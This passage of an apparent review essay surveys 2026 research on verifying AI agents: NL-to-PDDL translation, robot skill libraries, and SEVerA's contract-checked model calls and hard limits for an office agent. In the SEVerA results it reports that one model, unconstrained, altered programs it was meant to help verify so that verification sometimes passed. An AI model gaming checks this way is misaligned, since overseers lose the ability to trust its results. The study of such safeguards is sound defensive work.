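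Newer results vary widely with the kind of request. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the domain file and a description of each problem. The system accepted an answer only if it had valid syntax, used the domain's terms correctly, led to a valid plan and passed a review by the same model acting as critic. Otherwise the model received feedback and tried again, with a limit of three attempts. The table shows the results when the prompt also included one worked example.

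| Problems | Accepted by the system | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, similar domains | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Problems with durations or quantities | 73.3% | 6.7% |

Without the worked example, the match rate on Planetarium was 26.7%, close to GPT-4o's old score. The last two rows use a stricter comparison, which requires files to be identical except for naming and order. A mismatch isn't always an error, because a problem can have more than one correct description. But the company would want to investigate a system that accepts 73% of files when 7% match.

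The critic doesn't provide that second look. Rosa and colleagues read 24 of its decisions and compared each problem file with the original description. Three of the 12 files it accepted misrepresented the task, and eight of the 12 it rejected were faithful. They report the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both much stronger models. The descriptions were also easier than a manager's messages, since software had generated the AutoPlanBench ones from the reference files.

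*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports far better results with informal goals written by video game testers. All six models tested were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%, which still means a wrong goal for about one request in 25. The models had to translate only the goal, in a setting already described formally.

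The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that models do well when the terms they need are already defined. "Settle Friday's invoices" is such a request, since its goal is a list of invoices to mark as paid. Negotiating requires defining new terms and a rule for when one deal is better than another. Planetarium doesn't test whether models can do this because, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, it supplies fixed domains, and only three of them.

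The certified skills would still catch a translation that makes the agent pay an invoice twice, but they would not catch one that leaves out the manager's instruction to hold the printer's payment.

### What agents do with a library they can extend

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that write programs for simulated robots. The study covered nine tasks and 631 experimental configurations, with about 28,000 runs. The researchers compared models on five of the tasks, including hanging a wrench on a hook, plugging in a USB-C cable and dropping syringes into a disposal box.

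Each model received basic tools, about 30 general skills and the scripts from a human expert's program for the same task. It could combine these or write new code. It then revised its program twice, each time after receiving a report on how the program had performed in four training scenes. The researchers scored each version on ten other scenes and repeated the whole process, normally five times per task.

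The models had the expert's scripts but not the code that connected them, so they had to work out how to combine the scripts. The expert's complete solution succeeded 82% of the time, while the models' first attempts succeeded between 33% and 67% of the time.

| Model | New code in first program | First attempt | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (one of three settings) | 24% | 45% | 74% |
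| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12% | 44% | 64% |
| Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra | 4–7% | 38–45% | 44–48% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills are "a boundary for weaker models but a scaffold for stronger ones". The models that improved most kept parts of the library and replaced others with new code. This is a problem for a certified library because the new code has no certificate. The study can't show that new code caused the improvement, since better models may both write more of it and repair their programs better. The researchers also didn't test the models with new code forbidden, which would have measured what a company loses by insisting on certified skills.

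In other experiments in the study, Opus 5 had the general skills but not the expert's scripts. Its first attempts succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 45% with the scripts. It reached 52% after up to five revisions, while with the scripts it reached 74% after two. The gap between 52% and 74% is slightly overstated, because the 74% is the best test score of any version so far, while the 52% comes from a version chosen on separate scenes. The first-attempt scores don't have this problem, and they show how much of the expert's knowledge was in the scripts.

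Part of that knowledge was about geometry. A syringe 150 mm long has to go through an opening 55 mm wide, so the robot must turn it upright first. Of 19 first programs that agents wrote without the expert's scripts, 17 carried or released the syringe flat over the opening. A contract requiring the syringe to be upright before release would have exposed the mistake, if somebody had thought to write one. After feedback, the agents often corrected it by adding fixed heights and clearances, whereas the expert's program modelled the obstacles. Fixed numbers may work in every scene that resembles the training scenes but fail in a different one, and it is hard to write down the assumption under which they are safe.

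Before accepting a revision, the system checked that the program named only permitted tools and didn't construct a tool's name while running. It rejected 9% of revisions at first, always because of a constructed name, and all of them passed after one correction. This check is much weaker than Metere's proof of capability containment, but the result suggests that agents can easily write new code in a form that a program can check for permissions. All of these experiments took place in simulation, so they don't show how often the programs would work on real robots.

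### SEVerA: proving the limits of a program that a model writes

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves properties of the programs that a model writes. A person supplies a hard specification, with a precondition and a postcondition that must hold for every input, and a score for how useful the results are. A planning model then writes an agent program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may call other models, whose answers are unpredictable.

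SEVerA puts a wrapper around each of those calls:

1. The wrapper checks the model's answer against a contract for that call.
2. If the answer fails, the wrapper reports which conditions it broke and asks again, up to five attempts in all.
3. If no attempt passes, the wrapper runs a *fallback*, a piece of ordinary code with a proof that its output always meets the contract.

Every answer that leaves the wrapper has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so the contract holds whatever the model does. The verifier uses such contracts to prove that the whole program meets the hard specification. If it can't, the planning model revises the program.

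A SEVerA certificate remains valid after retraining because, unlike the certificate of a learned skill, it does not depend on the model. The system can therefore keep training the models inside a verified program to raise their scores.

The planning model also writes the contracts for individual calls. This is safe because the proof of the whole program fails if a contract is too weak, and a model can safely guess the assumption in assume-guarantee reasoning for the same reason. The proof can still succeed, however, if the person's hard specification is too weak. SEVerA also relies on the person's checking programs, the stated properties of library functions, and the software that translates Dafny into Python, without verifying any of them.

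In the office, the model might propose an offer with a price, a quantity and a duration. The wrapper would calculate the total and reject any offer above €10,000. The fallback could be a fixed message saying that the agent needs to consult the manager. The contract can include only conditions that a program can compute for a specific answer, so it can require that the offer is within the limit but not that the offer is a good one.

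### What the guarantees cost

SEVerA's programs broke no hard constraint in any of the four kinds of task that Banerjee and colleagues tested. The programs' success rate depended on how much of the task the constraint covered.

| Task | Proved for every valid input | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add the hints a verifier needs to check a program | the program itself doesn't change | 97.0% on one benchmark, 89.1% on another |
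| Turn a school maths problem into a formula | the formula is well formed | 66.0% |
| Serve airline customers | each tool call follows the coded policy | 52.6% |
| Serve retail customers | each tool call follows the coded policy | 53.6% |

The first row shows why a narrow constraint can matter. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered the program it was supposed to help verify in 8% to 10% of cases, which sometimes made verification succeed. In the second row, every answer is a valid formula, but a third are wrong. In the customer service tests, the agent followed the policy every time but failed to resolve nearly half the requests.

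A fourth kind of task was to find a formula that fits noisy data and stays within known bounds. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems.

The constraints didn't reduce success in these tests. The customer service agents used Qwen3-8B, a small model. Without SEVerA, it broke the policy in 76% of retail conversations and resolved 11% of the requests. A version of SEVerA with no constraints resolved 49.4% of retail and 44.7% of airline requests. The full system resolved about four more of the roughly 97 retail conversations and three more of the roughly 38 airline conversations. This is a much better result than the verifier tax, though the improvement is small. Banerjee and colleagues argue that constraints help by ruling out shortcuts early, so that the planning model focuses on better programs. That is plausible, and the stronger gains in verifying programs support it, but the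 customer service results are too small to settle the question.

The guarantee takes extra time, since adding hints to programs took about 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as asking the model directly. It also depends partly on a fallback that gives up on the task. The fallback produced the final answer in 2% of maths problems and 22% of airline conversations, and a system that used only the fallback would have succeeded in at most 5% of cases in either test. Banerjee and colleagues call programs of this sort "safe but ineffective", and a company that relies on the guarantee has to accept some of them.

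### Can a few hard limits be enough?

SEVerA supports a hopeful answer to the dilemma: a company could prove a small number of hard limits, enforce them whatever the agent is doing, and use tests to judge how well it does each job. It wouldn't need a complete specification for every task, because the same limits would apply to all of them. If every payment goes through `pay`, for example, a new and unproved negotiation skill still can't overdraw the account or pay an invoice twice. An agent could then develop new skills without a new proof for each job, much as Drexler imagined services that develop new services.

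But the negotiation skill can also harm the company without paying anything. It can use `send_message` to agree to a contract, which creates a debt, and none of the office's three rules covers debts. The company needs a new limit on commitments before it can safely allow the new task. Open-ended work keeps introducing effects like this, and somebody has to notice each one. Dantas and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because writing formal safety rules takes experts and doesn't scale to all the areas where people use agents.

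Testing can't easily make up for what the specification leaves out, because a poor negotiation may look like a good one. If the supplier would have agreed to 8% off and the agent settled for 3%, the company sees only a 3% saving. The company could run practice negotiations in which it knows the supplier's lowest acceptable price, but real suppliers may behave differently from simulated ones.

On the sceptical view, the most important tasks are often open-ended. A skill for prescribing medicine can be proven never to exceed the maximum dose and still prescribe the wrong drug. A hiring skill can be proven never to read an applicant's age and still favour younger applicants based on the year they left school. Each proof rules out a real harm, but most of the risk lies in the judgement, which the proof doesn't cover.

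Which view is right depends on how the harm happens. When an agent can do damage only through a few channels, such as payments, file deletion and server access, and a program can measure what passes through them, hard limits give strong protection even on unplanned tasks. When the damage comes from the meaning of a message or a poor decision within the rules, the limits leave the agent about as trustworthy as its tests show it to be. A hospital using a prescription-writing skill would therefore still need a doctor to check each prescription, and the doctor's time would limit how many the skill could write.
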